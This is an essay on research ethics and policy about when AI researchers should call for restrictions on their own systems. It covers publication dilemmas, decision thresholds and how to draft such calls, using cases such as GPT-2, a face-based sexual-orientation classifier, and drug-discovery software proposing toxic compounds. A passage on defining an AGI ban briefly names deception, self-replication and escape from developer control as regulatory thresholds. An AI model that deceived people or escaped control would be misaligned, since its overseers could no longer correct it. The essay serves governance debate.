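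OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

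The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it. They feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

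The OpenAI dispute did not concern a paper or a call for restriction, and the paper in the Google dispute did not call for a ban. Neither case shows what happens to employees who ask in a paper that nobody deploy their company's system, and outsiders cannot tell which accounts of the disputes are right. Other employees have to decide what to write without knowing these things, and some will be cautious. In Granovetter's model, their thresholds for speaking would rise.

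### Approval before publication

A company can also prevent a call without dismissing anyone, by refusing to approve the paper. Shortly after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, such as face analysis, and that managers had asked some authors to write more positively about the company's technology. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its approval process, adding a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategically important.

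Companies have some good reasons to review papers before publication, since a paper can reveal trade secrets, personal data or a security flaw that engineers have not yet fixed. But a reviewer who is allowed to delete a trade secret can usually delete a recommendation too, and readers of the published paper would not know. If a company's papers contain no calls for restriction, this is therefore weak evidence of what its researchers think.

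Published calls may be a biased sample of the calls researchers want to make. Suppose researchers at one company want to make 100 calls, 50 of which would mainly burden the company and 50 its competitors. If managers approve 20% of the first kind and 90% of the second, the company will publish 10 calls that burden it and 45 that burden its competitors. About 82% of the published calls would then favor the company, even if every author were sincere.

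### Restrictions that burden competitors

A company can profit from a rule that it also has to obey. Imagine a compulsory safety test that costs $10 million per model. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay, but ten start-ups with $20 million in annual sales each might close. If the large company won half of their combined sales and kept 30% of that as profit, it would gain

0.5 × $200 million × 0.3 = $30 million a year,

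three times the cost of testing one model. It would make this profit even if the test did nothing for safety. A ban on releasing models for anyone to download could similarly help companies that sell access to models they keep private.

People seem to take motives into account. In Beall and colleagues' experiment, participants found Dr Wilson more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public and less credible if they thought he was promoting himself. Thinking that he wanted to persuade people did not make them find him less credible. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already liked Wilson may have assumed better motives. The researchers also cite earlier research in which people trusted university scientists more than privately funded ones, and trusted speakers more when they seemed to act against their own interests.

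Researchers outside companies can have conflicts of interest too. A university group that studies AI safety may receive more grants if the public is alarmed, and an academic who makes a dramatic demand may get more attention than one who reports an error rate.

Readers can therefore learn something by asking who would lose money under a proposed restriction. If the Parkinson's team worked for an insurer, its request that insurers not use the model would cost its employer money and be hard to dismiss as self-serving. If it worked for a company selling a rival blood test, a ban on all voice screening would remove a competitor, and readers should want stronger evidence that the ban needs to be so broad. The model would produce the same false alarms in both cases, and anyone with the model and suitable recordings could check them.

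## Whether publishing a method defeats the call to restrict it

Outsiders can check the Parkinson's team's error rates only if the team gives them the model or enough detail to rebuild it. But an insurer could use the same material to run the model. A team that explains how to build something and asks people not to use it may therefore spread the ability to build it faster than it persuades people to hold back, because readers who ignore the request still learn the method.

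How serious this objection is depends on three questions:

- Would others have found the method anyway?
- Does publication help defenders more than attackers?
- Does the warning itself draw attention to the danger?

An attacker here is anyone who would misuse the method, including the insurer, and a defender is anyone who could prevent the harm, such as a regulator or a patients' group.

### Methods that others might find

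In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but held back the full version because people could use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months, and the full one in November. By then two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) write in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the students wanted to show that an attacker could do the same, and that withholding part of the work was futile.

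The students already knew from OpenAI that the method worked and roughly how it worked. Their success shows that competent readers can repeat a partly published method, but not that anyone would have found it without that information.

Researchers also argue that holding back is pointless because another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten teams find a dangerous method and each publishes because it expects the other nine to, the method spreads even if all ten wanted to keep it quiet. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, adds that people imitate restraint as well as recklessness, and that major advances are not inevitable.

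But one team that publishes can undo everyone else's restraint. If each of the ten teams independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Restraint may then only delay publication. The delay can still be useful if defenders use the time to prepare, as Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*.

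### Attackers and defenders

In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider which attackers benefit from publication. It mainly helps those who could not discover the method themselves but could apply it after reading the paper.

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a method if they could. Fifty could work it out alone, and 300, including those 50, could apply it after reading a full description with code, so publication adds 250 attackers. If the authors leave out the code and only 120 people can apply what remains, publication adds 70.

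Publication may also help defenders, by giving them ideas for a remedy or alerting them to a danger they had missed. How much it helps depends on whether they would have known anyway, how many people start looking for a remedy, whether one exists, and how easily it spreads. Suppose publication leads to a remedy that protects a share d of the potential victims. If every attacker does equal harm, and nobody would have found the remedy otherwise, publication reduces the total harm only if

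300 × (1 − d) < 50,

which means that the remedy must protect more than 83% of the victims. Without the code, the threshold falls to 58%.

Software security often meets such a condition. Programmers can usually fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and many computers install the update automatically. Attackers are also quite likely to find a flaw without help. If 200 of the 300 could have done so, the remedy would need to protect only a third of the victims. Researchers who find a flaw therefore tend to tell the software's maker first and publish the details later.

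Many AI researchers borrowed this reasoning. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the immediate release of his team's text generator by comparing it with security research, where defenders need access to the tools that attackers might use. Shevlane and Dafoe object that attacks using AI often exploit social habits, which people cannot change quickly. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Giving up that habit would be disruptive.

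Software that detects AI output offers only partial protection. The team behind Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls. A defender like Facebook, which has many AI researchers, may learn little from a paper that it could not have worked out itself.

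Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from examples and do not measure misuse. They also leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, which could outweigh the harm.

They expected code to matter most to less capable attackers, since experts could reconstruct it from the paper. That assumption has become less secure since 2020 because coding agents can now do much of the reconstruction for non-experts. Leaving out the code therefore probably excludes fewer attackers than it used to.

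### Warnings as advertisements

The idea alone can be enough for a skilled attacker to start working. If the misuse is obvious, a warning tells attackers little that is new, but it also does little to alert defenders. A warning is most useful to both when nobody has thought of the misuse before.

The Parkinson's paper already shows that a minute of speech can reveal the disease, so an insurer learns almost nothing new from the added sentence "Insurers should not use this model on applicants." The request could still attract journalists who would have ignored a paper on speech analysis, and some insurers might hear of the model from their coverage. Silence can also attract attention, as it did when papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing.

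### Inferring sexual orientation from photographs

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published a study showing that software could infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They trained it on more than 35,000 pictures from a dating website. In *Author Note*, a commentary they last updated in 2022, they report that when given one gay and one straight person, the software could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women.

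The 91% figure applies to pairs of men, and only when the software had five pictures of each. It does not mean the software would be right about 91% of the men in a crowd. In the researchers' example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 47 of the 100 men the software rated most likely to be gay were gay. A police force that acted on the list would wrongly accuse the other 53.

With permission from Stanford's ethics board, Kosinski posted anonymised data and code for analysing them, but he lists no ready-made program for classifying new photographs. The two researchers say they gave no advantage to anyone who wants to invade people's privacy, because they used standard methods and widely available tools. They had hesitated to publish, but decided that policymakers and gay people needed to know about the risk.

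They did not ask for a ban. They hoped to inform privacy policy, but doubted that even the best laws could stop hackers or foreign intelligence services. In their view, the safety of gay people depends more on human rights and a tolerant society.

Others might well have found the method on their own. Kosinski and Wang cite patents and press reports as evidence that companies and governments were already trying to infer intimate traits from faces. Two later studies replicated their result, but those researchers had the original to follow. Hagendorff reports that John Leuner, who carried out one of the replications, kept the source of his photographs secret to reduce the threat. A persecuting government with a few competent programmers might still benefit from publication, because it could copy the method but would be unlikely to have thought of it.

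The benefit to defenders is harder to see. After Kosinski warned in 2013 that Facebook "Likes" revealed personal traits, Facebook stopped making them public within weeks, and that one decision protected all its users. Nobody can hide everyone's faces that way, and the two researchers think few people would agree to cover theirs. A law can help in some countries. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits using faces and other biometric data to infer an individual's sexual orientation, but it cannot protect people in countries where gay sex is a crime.

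Two American advocacy groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, attacked the study. GLAAD's Jim Halloran said such "reckless findings" could serve as a weapon, while Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign called the study "junk science" and wanted Stanford to distance itself from it, according to Silicon Republic's *Claim that AI can tell sexual orientation vilified by LGBTQ organisations*. Kosinski and Wang called the reaction a smear campaign. The two criticisms are compatible, because inaccurate software can still be dangerous. If the police believe its output, they may arrest people it has misclassified.

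Other critics disputed the explanation for the result. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* argues that some of the differences between the groups were in superficial features such as eyeshadow, not in facial structure. Kosinski and Wang answer that the outline of the face alone was over 70% accurate for men and over 60% for women, and that people whose grooming reveals their orientation still lose their privacy. Which explanation is right matters to defenders, because people can change their make-up for a photograph but not their jaw. The critics could make their argument because Wang and Kosinski's paper included composite pictures of each group. If the two had published only a warning, outsiders would have had much less to examine.

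### Misusing drug-discovery software

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory invited it to speak at a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the company's researchers tested whether their software could propose harmful substances. The software produced 40,000 candidates within hours, including some known chemical weapons. Nobody made any of them. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two experts on weapons control described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

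Ekins and his co-authors published the general idea and the outcome but withheld details of the approach, though reviewers could see them. The Swiss laboratory checked the text before submission. In a set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins says the editor and reviewers then cut more, even though the authors had already censored themselves. Publication took five months.

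According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the authors asked for discussion at scientific conferences, impact statements in grant applications, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and more ethics training for students. They also suggested that developers let people use models through a controlled online interface, and share code and data only on request. This last proposal is a deployment restriction, which the company said it would apply to its own future models.

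The data scientist von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied that specialists had long known such software could be misused. He added that a candidate on a screen is far from a usable weapon, and he saw no reason for anyone to want a new weapon when the old ones are deadly enough. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hindered medical research without stopping a determined state.

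If von Csefalvay is right, the paper gave attackers very little and did not teach specialists much. It would mainly have benefited people outside the specialty, many of whom did take notice. Ekins lists contacts with the White House, the FBI and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and coverage in more than a dozen news outlets. The list includes only people who got in touch, so readers cannot tell from it whether the publicity also gave someone a harmful idea. Ekins himself asks whether the publication should have happened at all.

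Withholding the details also limited what readers could verify. A 2026 review of cancer drug research, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, describes the paper as a warning and not a recipe. It points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but didn't show that the new candidates were toxic, because nobody had tested them. Testing them would have required making possible weapons.

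### Four alternatives to full publication

A team that fears misuse can reduce the risk by giving up some of the evidence for its warning. The table shows how this would work for the Parkinson's team.

| Alternative | What the team would do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Not building the system | Warn, from earlier studies of speech, that such a model is possible | The earlier studies, but no error rate |
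| Withholding parts | Publish the error rates and keep the model private | The arithmetic, but the error rates only with the team's help |
| Informing affected parties first | Show the model to regulators and patients' groups before publishing | Nothing until publication, unless they are among those informed |
| Publishing the argument without the method | Explain why any model with 90% accuracy would raise many false alarms | The reasoning, but not whether a model can reach 90% |

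Not building a system is the safest choice if its only likely use is harmful. Hagendorff thinks this makes sense only for narrow areas of applied research, since general methods have many uses. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks at the start of a project, as medical researchers do when they submit plans to an ethics board. But researchers who don't build the system can only predict the harm, and a prediction is easier to dismiss than a result. A company that wanted to sell voice screening could then say that the Parkinson's team had never shown the problem to be real.

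Researchers can withhold a method to different degrees. Hagendorff lists eight levels of availability, from an idea through a detailed paper, training data and a trained model to a finished product. The researchers behind Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, published only an outline of the algorithm to avoid harming online poker. Readers could study the idea but could not run the program to confirm how well it played.

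Controlled access can recover some of that loss. If the Parkinson's team kept its model on its server and let an independent laboratory submit 400 new recordings, the laboratory could estimate an accuracy of 90% with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The laboratory could not inspect the model to find out why it failed, and the team would decide who got access.

Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restricting release can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups, and that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is delaying a paper to prevent harm or to protect its lead over competitors, because they see no paper in either case.

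Informing affected parties before publication works best when a few organisations can fix the problem. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. Before publishing, they worked with manufacturers to improve the software, but the improved version still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. They left sensitive data and code out of the paper and gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that vets anyone who asks for access.

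The journal accepted this arrangement, but Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the test looked weak and that the improved software still failed often. Outsiders could criticise the published results but needed approval from IBBIS to examine the withheld material. That is still more open than leaving the choice to the authors, who have an interest in who checks their work.

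Wang and Kosinski could not have copied this approach as easily, because no small group of companies could have changed how faces look. The Parkinson's team's situation is somewhere in between. The team could warn insurance regulators before publishing, but a regulator might take years to write a rule, and the team would have to decide how long to wait.

Authors can also argue for restricting a method without publishing it in full. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises researchers who find a weakness in DNA screening to take as few steps as possible toward a real biological hazard. The gene drive paper partly did this by proposing a method before its authors had built a working drive. Kulshrestha and Mayer, by contrast, published a working design for scanning encrypted messages, which was available to any government that wanted to build such a system.

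## When a call is justified and what it should say

A team that has decided how much of its work to publish still has to decide whether to ask for a restriction. That requires comparing the harm a restriction would prevent with the benefits people would lose.

### A decision rule

Suppose a technology is harmful with probability p. If it is harmful, restricting it prevents a net harm H. If it is not, restricting it costs people a net benefit B. On average, a restriction does more good than harm when

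p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B ÷ (B + H).

If H is nine times B, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so a restriction can be worthwhile even when the technology is probably harmless. If H and B are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Medicine has the same rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe a doctor who cannot order more tests and has to decide whether to treat a patient. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above a threshold that depends on the treatment's benefits and harms. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain before they give chemotherapy. Neither work is about AI, so applying the rule to research papers, with a restriction in place of a treatment,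 is an inference.

The simple rule assumes that the restriction prevents all of the harm. If careful users obey a restriction and careless ones ignore it, it can prevent only a share e of the harm while still eliminating the whole benefit. The threshold then becomes B ÷ (B + e × H). With H nine times B and half of the harm prevented, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5.5, or 18%.

The threshold also depends on values. Someone who gives lost benefits twice as much weight would have a threshold of 2 ÷ (2 + 9), also 18%. Djulbegovic and colleagues added a term to the medical rule because patients differ in how much they mind a treatment's harms compared with those of the disease.

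Authors may know p better than anyone else, at least where it depends on how their system fails, but they have no special authority over B and H, which depend on other people's lives and preferences. They should therefore state p separately from the values they assume for B and H, so readers who disagree with those values can work out their own threshold.

Sometimes the failure is practically certain, and the question is how much harm it would do. The Parkinson's model would wrongly flag about 99 of every 1,000 applicants and correctly flag nine. Suppose an early warning helps an ill applicant five times as much as a wrongful refusal harms a healthy one. The benefit of nine warnings then equals the harm of 45 wrongful refusals, so banning insurers from using the model is worthwhile if they would refuse cover to more than 45 of the 99. The team measured how many applicants the model flags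 correctly and wrongly, but not how many people insurers would refuse. The factor of five is a value judgment.

A moratorium changes both H and B. For example, people might use a technology for ten years, with 9 units of net harm a year if it is harmful and 1 unit of benefit a year if it is not. A ten-year ban would prevent 90 units of harm or forgo 10 units of benefit, so its threshold is 10%. A one-year moratorium would prevent 9 or forgo 1, so its threshold is also 10%. Shortening a restriction reduces the stakes but does not by itself make the restriction easier to justify.

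The threshold falls if researchers use the one-year moratorium to find out whether the technology is harmful, and the restriction continues only if it is. The moratorium then prevents all 90 units of harm if the technology is harmful and loses 1 unit of benefit if it is not, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 91, or 1.1%. At a 5% probability of harm, a one-year moratorium with conclusive tests would be worthwhile, but a ten-year ban would not.

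This advantage disappears if researchers can run the same tests while people use the technology and the developer can withdraw it afterwards. The moratorium would then prevent only the first year's harm, and its threshold would go back up to 10%. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the case for testing first is stronger for downloadable models than for those a company runs on its own servers.

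### The parts of a usable call

Readers can apply the rule only to a call that includes the information the rule requires, which suggests that a call should have seven parts. No conference requires all seven. The last column of the table shows what comes from published guidance and what is inferred.

| Part | What readers need it for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The exact technology and use | To know what p, B and H refer to | Inference from past calls, which worked better when they were specific |
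| Who should act | To judge whether the restriction could work | ICML's guidance for position papers |
| The finding that supports the call | To estimate p | ICML's rule that authors support all claims |
| The authors' confidence | To know how far the estimate of p could be wrong | Inference from the decision rule |
| The condition for lifting the restriction | To know when p has fallen far enough | Inference from past moratoria |
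| The cost of the restriction | To estimate B | Inference, supported by ICML's rule that position papers answer opposing views |
| The authors' interests | To decide how closely to check the rest | Inference from research on trust |

ICML also requires positions to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". A call for a restriction is hard to falsify if it gives no condition for lifting the restriction, because the authors have not said what evidence would change their minds.

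Authors can sometimes carry out part of a call themselves. NeurIPS wants anyone who releases a model to provide a licence that states the model's intended use and limitations. Under its Code of Ethics, researchers who see a security risk should "recommend or implement" protection against it. The Parkinson's team could forbid screening by insurers in its licence and ask regulators to deal with insurers who ignore the licence or build their own copy of the model.

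### Defining what to restrict

Defining what to ban or restrict is often the hardest part of writing a call. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 forum post, a lawyer criticised proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some campaigners define the target as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objected that a law has to take effect before the harm, and one defined only by the final outcome would take effect too late.

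Read literally, a ban on systems that "could" cause extinction might apply earlier. But for every system, a regulator would have to win an argument against a developer with its own experts about what that system might do in the future.

The lawyer preferred the approach of nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An inspector can weigh plutonium without predicting a war. For AI, the lawyer suggested, as examples, the abilities to replicate without human help, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive people systematically. A developer would be liable for building a system with such abilities, whatever its intentions and even if nobody had been harmed yet.

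An earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asked whether the difficulty of defining AGI really makes a ban unworkable, given that courts apply fuzzy definitions all the time. The lawyer replied that society can survive a wrong verdict about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but may not survive a mistake about AGI. The lawyer also expected companies to treat fines as a business expense and look for loopholes, as multinationals do with tax law.

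Some commenters disagreed. One pointed out that many proposals already use measurable limits, such as a ban on owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad. Another wanted to start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improved. A commenter who works in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its rules ambiguous and punishes companies that violate their spirit. A vague rule can therefore work if the regulator is competent and has wide discretion, but a research team cannot assume that such a regulator exists.

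Measurable definitions can also cover the wrong things. Another commenter cited the American ban on assault weapons, which listed specific models and features. Many of the features concerned a gun's appearance, and some more powerful hunting rifles remained legal.

Other definitions work at first and then go out of date. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article, describes how the United States restricted exports of supercomputers in the 1990s. In 1991 the limit was 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit to 85 billion, more than 400 times as high. By then, buyers could get around any limit by linking cheaper computers together.

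Companies may also design products to fall just outside a definition. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia sold modified versions there that complied. The government restricted the modified chips a year later. The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and updating it quickly. Authors who call for a restriction can likewise give their reason next to the measurable limit, so that a regulator knows what to preserve when the limit needs changing.

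*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target uses and impacts instead of technical specifications, and rely on technical measures sparingly. This suits the Parkinson's team because an inspector can observe whether the model is being run on insurance applicants, and a restriction on that use will still apply when the team changes the model's design. It suits AGI less well because a system that escaped its developer's control during testing could do harm before anyone had put it to use. A restriction on such a system has to refer to what it can do or to the resources needed to build it.

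### A vague call rewritten

Suppose the Parkinson's team first writes "This technology should be banned." A fuller version could read:

> Insurers should not use this model, or later versions of it, to screen applicants for Parkinson's disease. Our licence forbids this, and we ask insurance regulators to prohibit it. In our tests, the model was right for 90% of people with the disease and 90% of people without it. If 1% of applicants are ill, about 92% of the people it flags will be healthy. We are confident of these error rates for recordings like ours, but we did not test telephone calls, and we do not know how often insurers would refuse cover to people the model flags. The prohibition should end once an independent laboratory finds, on calls we have never heard, that the model wrongly flags no more than one healthy person in 1,000, and the law lets applicants refuse the test without penalty.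 Until then, the prohibition would deny an early warning to about nine ill people in every 1,000 applicants. Research and use by neurologists should continue. One of us owns shares in a company that sells a blood test for Parkinson's disease.

"This technology" could have meant every program that analyses speech, including those that help neurologists. The new text covers one use of one model and its later versions, so an insurer cannot avoid the restriction by waiting for an update. It leaves out rival models, which the team has not tested.

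The original wording, "should be banned", left out who should impose the ban. The new version names the insurers who should hold back and the regulators who could make them.

The finding now includes the share of flags that would be wrong, because the accuracy figure alone doesn't justify a restriction. The sentence on confidence separates what the team measured from what it assumes. Readers can see from the text that the case for the ban would be much weaker if insurers almost never refused anyone because of a flag.

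The condition for lifting the ban includes a number that others can check. If the laboratory tested 3,000 healthy callers and the model flagged none of them, the true false-positive rate would probably be below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if the model still found nine in ten of the ill applicants, about one flag in ten would be false. Other teams might reasonably choose a stricter or looser limit.

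*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how measures tend to become less reliable once developers optimise for them, so the laboratory needs calls that the team has never heard. The right to refuse addresses the objection about privacy, which better accuracy would not resolve.

The last three sentences limit the burden of the restriction and disclose a financial interest, which gives readers a reason to ask whether the condition for lifting the ban is stricter than necessary.

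### When to state only an implication

Some findings matter for policy without supporting any restriction. Suppose a team records how 200 volunteers type, and its program estimates the ages of 140 of them to within three years from their typing rhythm alone. A gambling site could use the method to keep children out, and a fraudster could use it to pick out elderly people. The team knows that the program works on its volunteers, but has no evidence of how often people would use it for either purpose.

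People would also disagree about the values. Someone who thinks the possible harm is three times the possible benefit has a threshold of 25%, while someone who thinks it is a third of the benefit has a threshold of 75%. If the team can say only that the probability of harm is between 10% and 90%, neither of them can use the rule to decide.

The team should write "A website could estimate a visitor's age from typing rhythm, without asking for it" and leave out "Websites should not do this." A legislator could use the implication to argue for a privacy law or for age checks. A recommendation would add only the authors' preference, and health researchers already make too many unjustified recommendations. If a later study found that fraudsters were using the method, its authors would have better grounds for calling for a ban or restriction.

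### Where to put the call

Many people read only the abstract, so they may miss a call that appears elsewhere. Kulshrestha and Mayer, for example, left their warning out of the abstract. An abstract has room for only a sentence or so about this, so the Parkinson's team could write "We ask insurers not to use the model on applicants, because most of the people it flagged would be healthy", and leave the conditions for later in the paper.

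The discussion section has room for the evidence and the uncertainty, and puts them close to the results that support them. However, NeurIPS counts any discussion of negative impacts toward the nine-page limit. The rewritten call is under 200 words, so a team with only one restriction to propose loses little space.

ICML doesn't limit the length of its impact statement, so it is a good place to state the restriction's drawbacks and the condition for lifting it. But readers may skip the section because they are used to seeing the conference's ready-made text there. An appendix is a worse place, because ICML lets reviewers ignore it and tells authors to put anything critical to the evaluation in the main body.

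Authors have more room in a companion position paper to answer opponents and compare other remedies. The title can state the call itself, as in "Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents", which the ELLIS Institute Tübingen listed among its contributions to ICML in 2026. But a companion paper takes longer to reach the public, and readers of the research paper may never see it.

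Most teams should probably put one sentence in the abstract and the full call in the discussion, and write a companion paper only if they want to restrict more than their own system. This is an inference from how the sections work, since neither conference advises authors on where to put a call. ICML requires a plain-language summary of each accepted paper, where authors could repeat the sentence for journalists and officials.

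For accepted papers, ICML publishes the original submission, the reviews and the discussion along with the final paper. Readers can therefore see whether the authors changed or removed a call after submission, although not always why.

### How a reviewer could judge it

Reviewers already assess arguments that they reject. On its form for position papers, ICML tells them not to comment on whether they agree. They rate the support for the position, its significance, its potential to inspire discussion, the clarity of the argument and the use of related work, each on a scale from 1 to 4. ICML has no such ratings for a call inside an ordinary research paper, but its reviewers could take the same approach and ask:

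- Do the results support the stated probability of harm?
- Does the restriction cover only systems and uses for which the authors have evidence?
- Have the authors described the cost fairly, including to people who would benefit from the technology?
- Could someone other than the authors check whether the condition for lifting the restriction has been met?

A reviewer can answer all of these questions without wanting the restriction. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% probability of harm. A reviewer who thinks the harm would be nine times the benefit would support a restriction, because for them any probability above 10% justifies one. A reviewer who thinks the harm and benefit would be equal has a threshold of 50% and would oppose it. Both can agree that the authors have shown the probability to be about 30% and have been open about the values they assumed.

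A reviewer who wants the restriction should be as willing to criticise a weak argument for it as a reviewer who doesn't. One way to check for bias is to ask whether the same evidence would be enough to support the opposite advice. If ten test conversations would not be enough to recommend a chatbot to every clinic, they are probably not enough to support a permanent ban either. A temporary restriction might need less evidence if the possible harm is severe.

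ICML's rules for research papers tell reviewers to rate soundness separately from significance and to reward authors who are open about potential harm. A reviewer should therefore not lower a paper's score just because its authors have warned against using their own model. But if a call is unsupported, the reviewer can ask the authors to justify it, narrow it or replace it with an implication. ICML suggests asking questions whose answers could change the evaluation. For example, a reviewer could ask whether the Parkinson's team has any recordings of telephone calls.

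Reviewers cannot easily judge authors' interests because both conferences hide their names. The Parkinson's team could still disclose in the submitted version that one author owns shares in a company that sells a rival test, without naming the author or the company. The conference's organisers, who can see the names, could check the declaration before publication.
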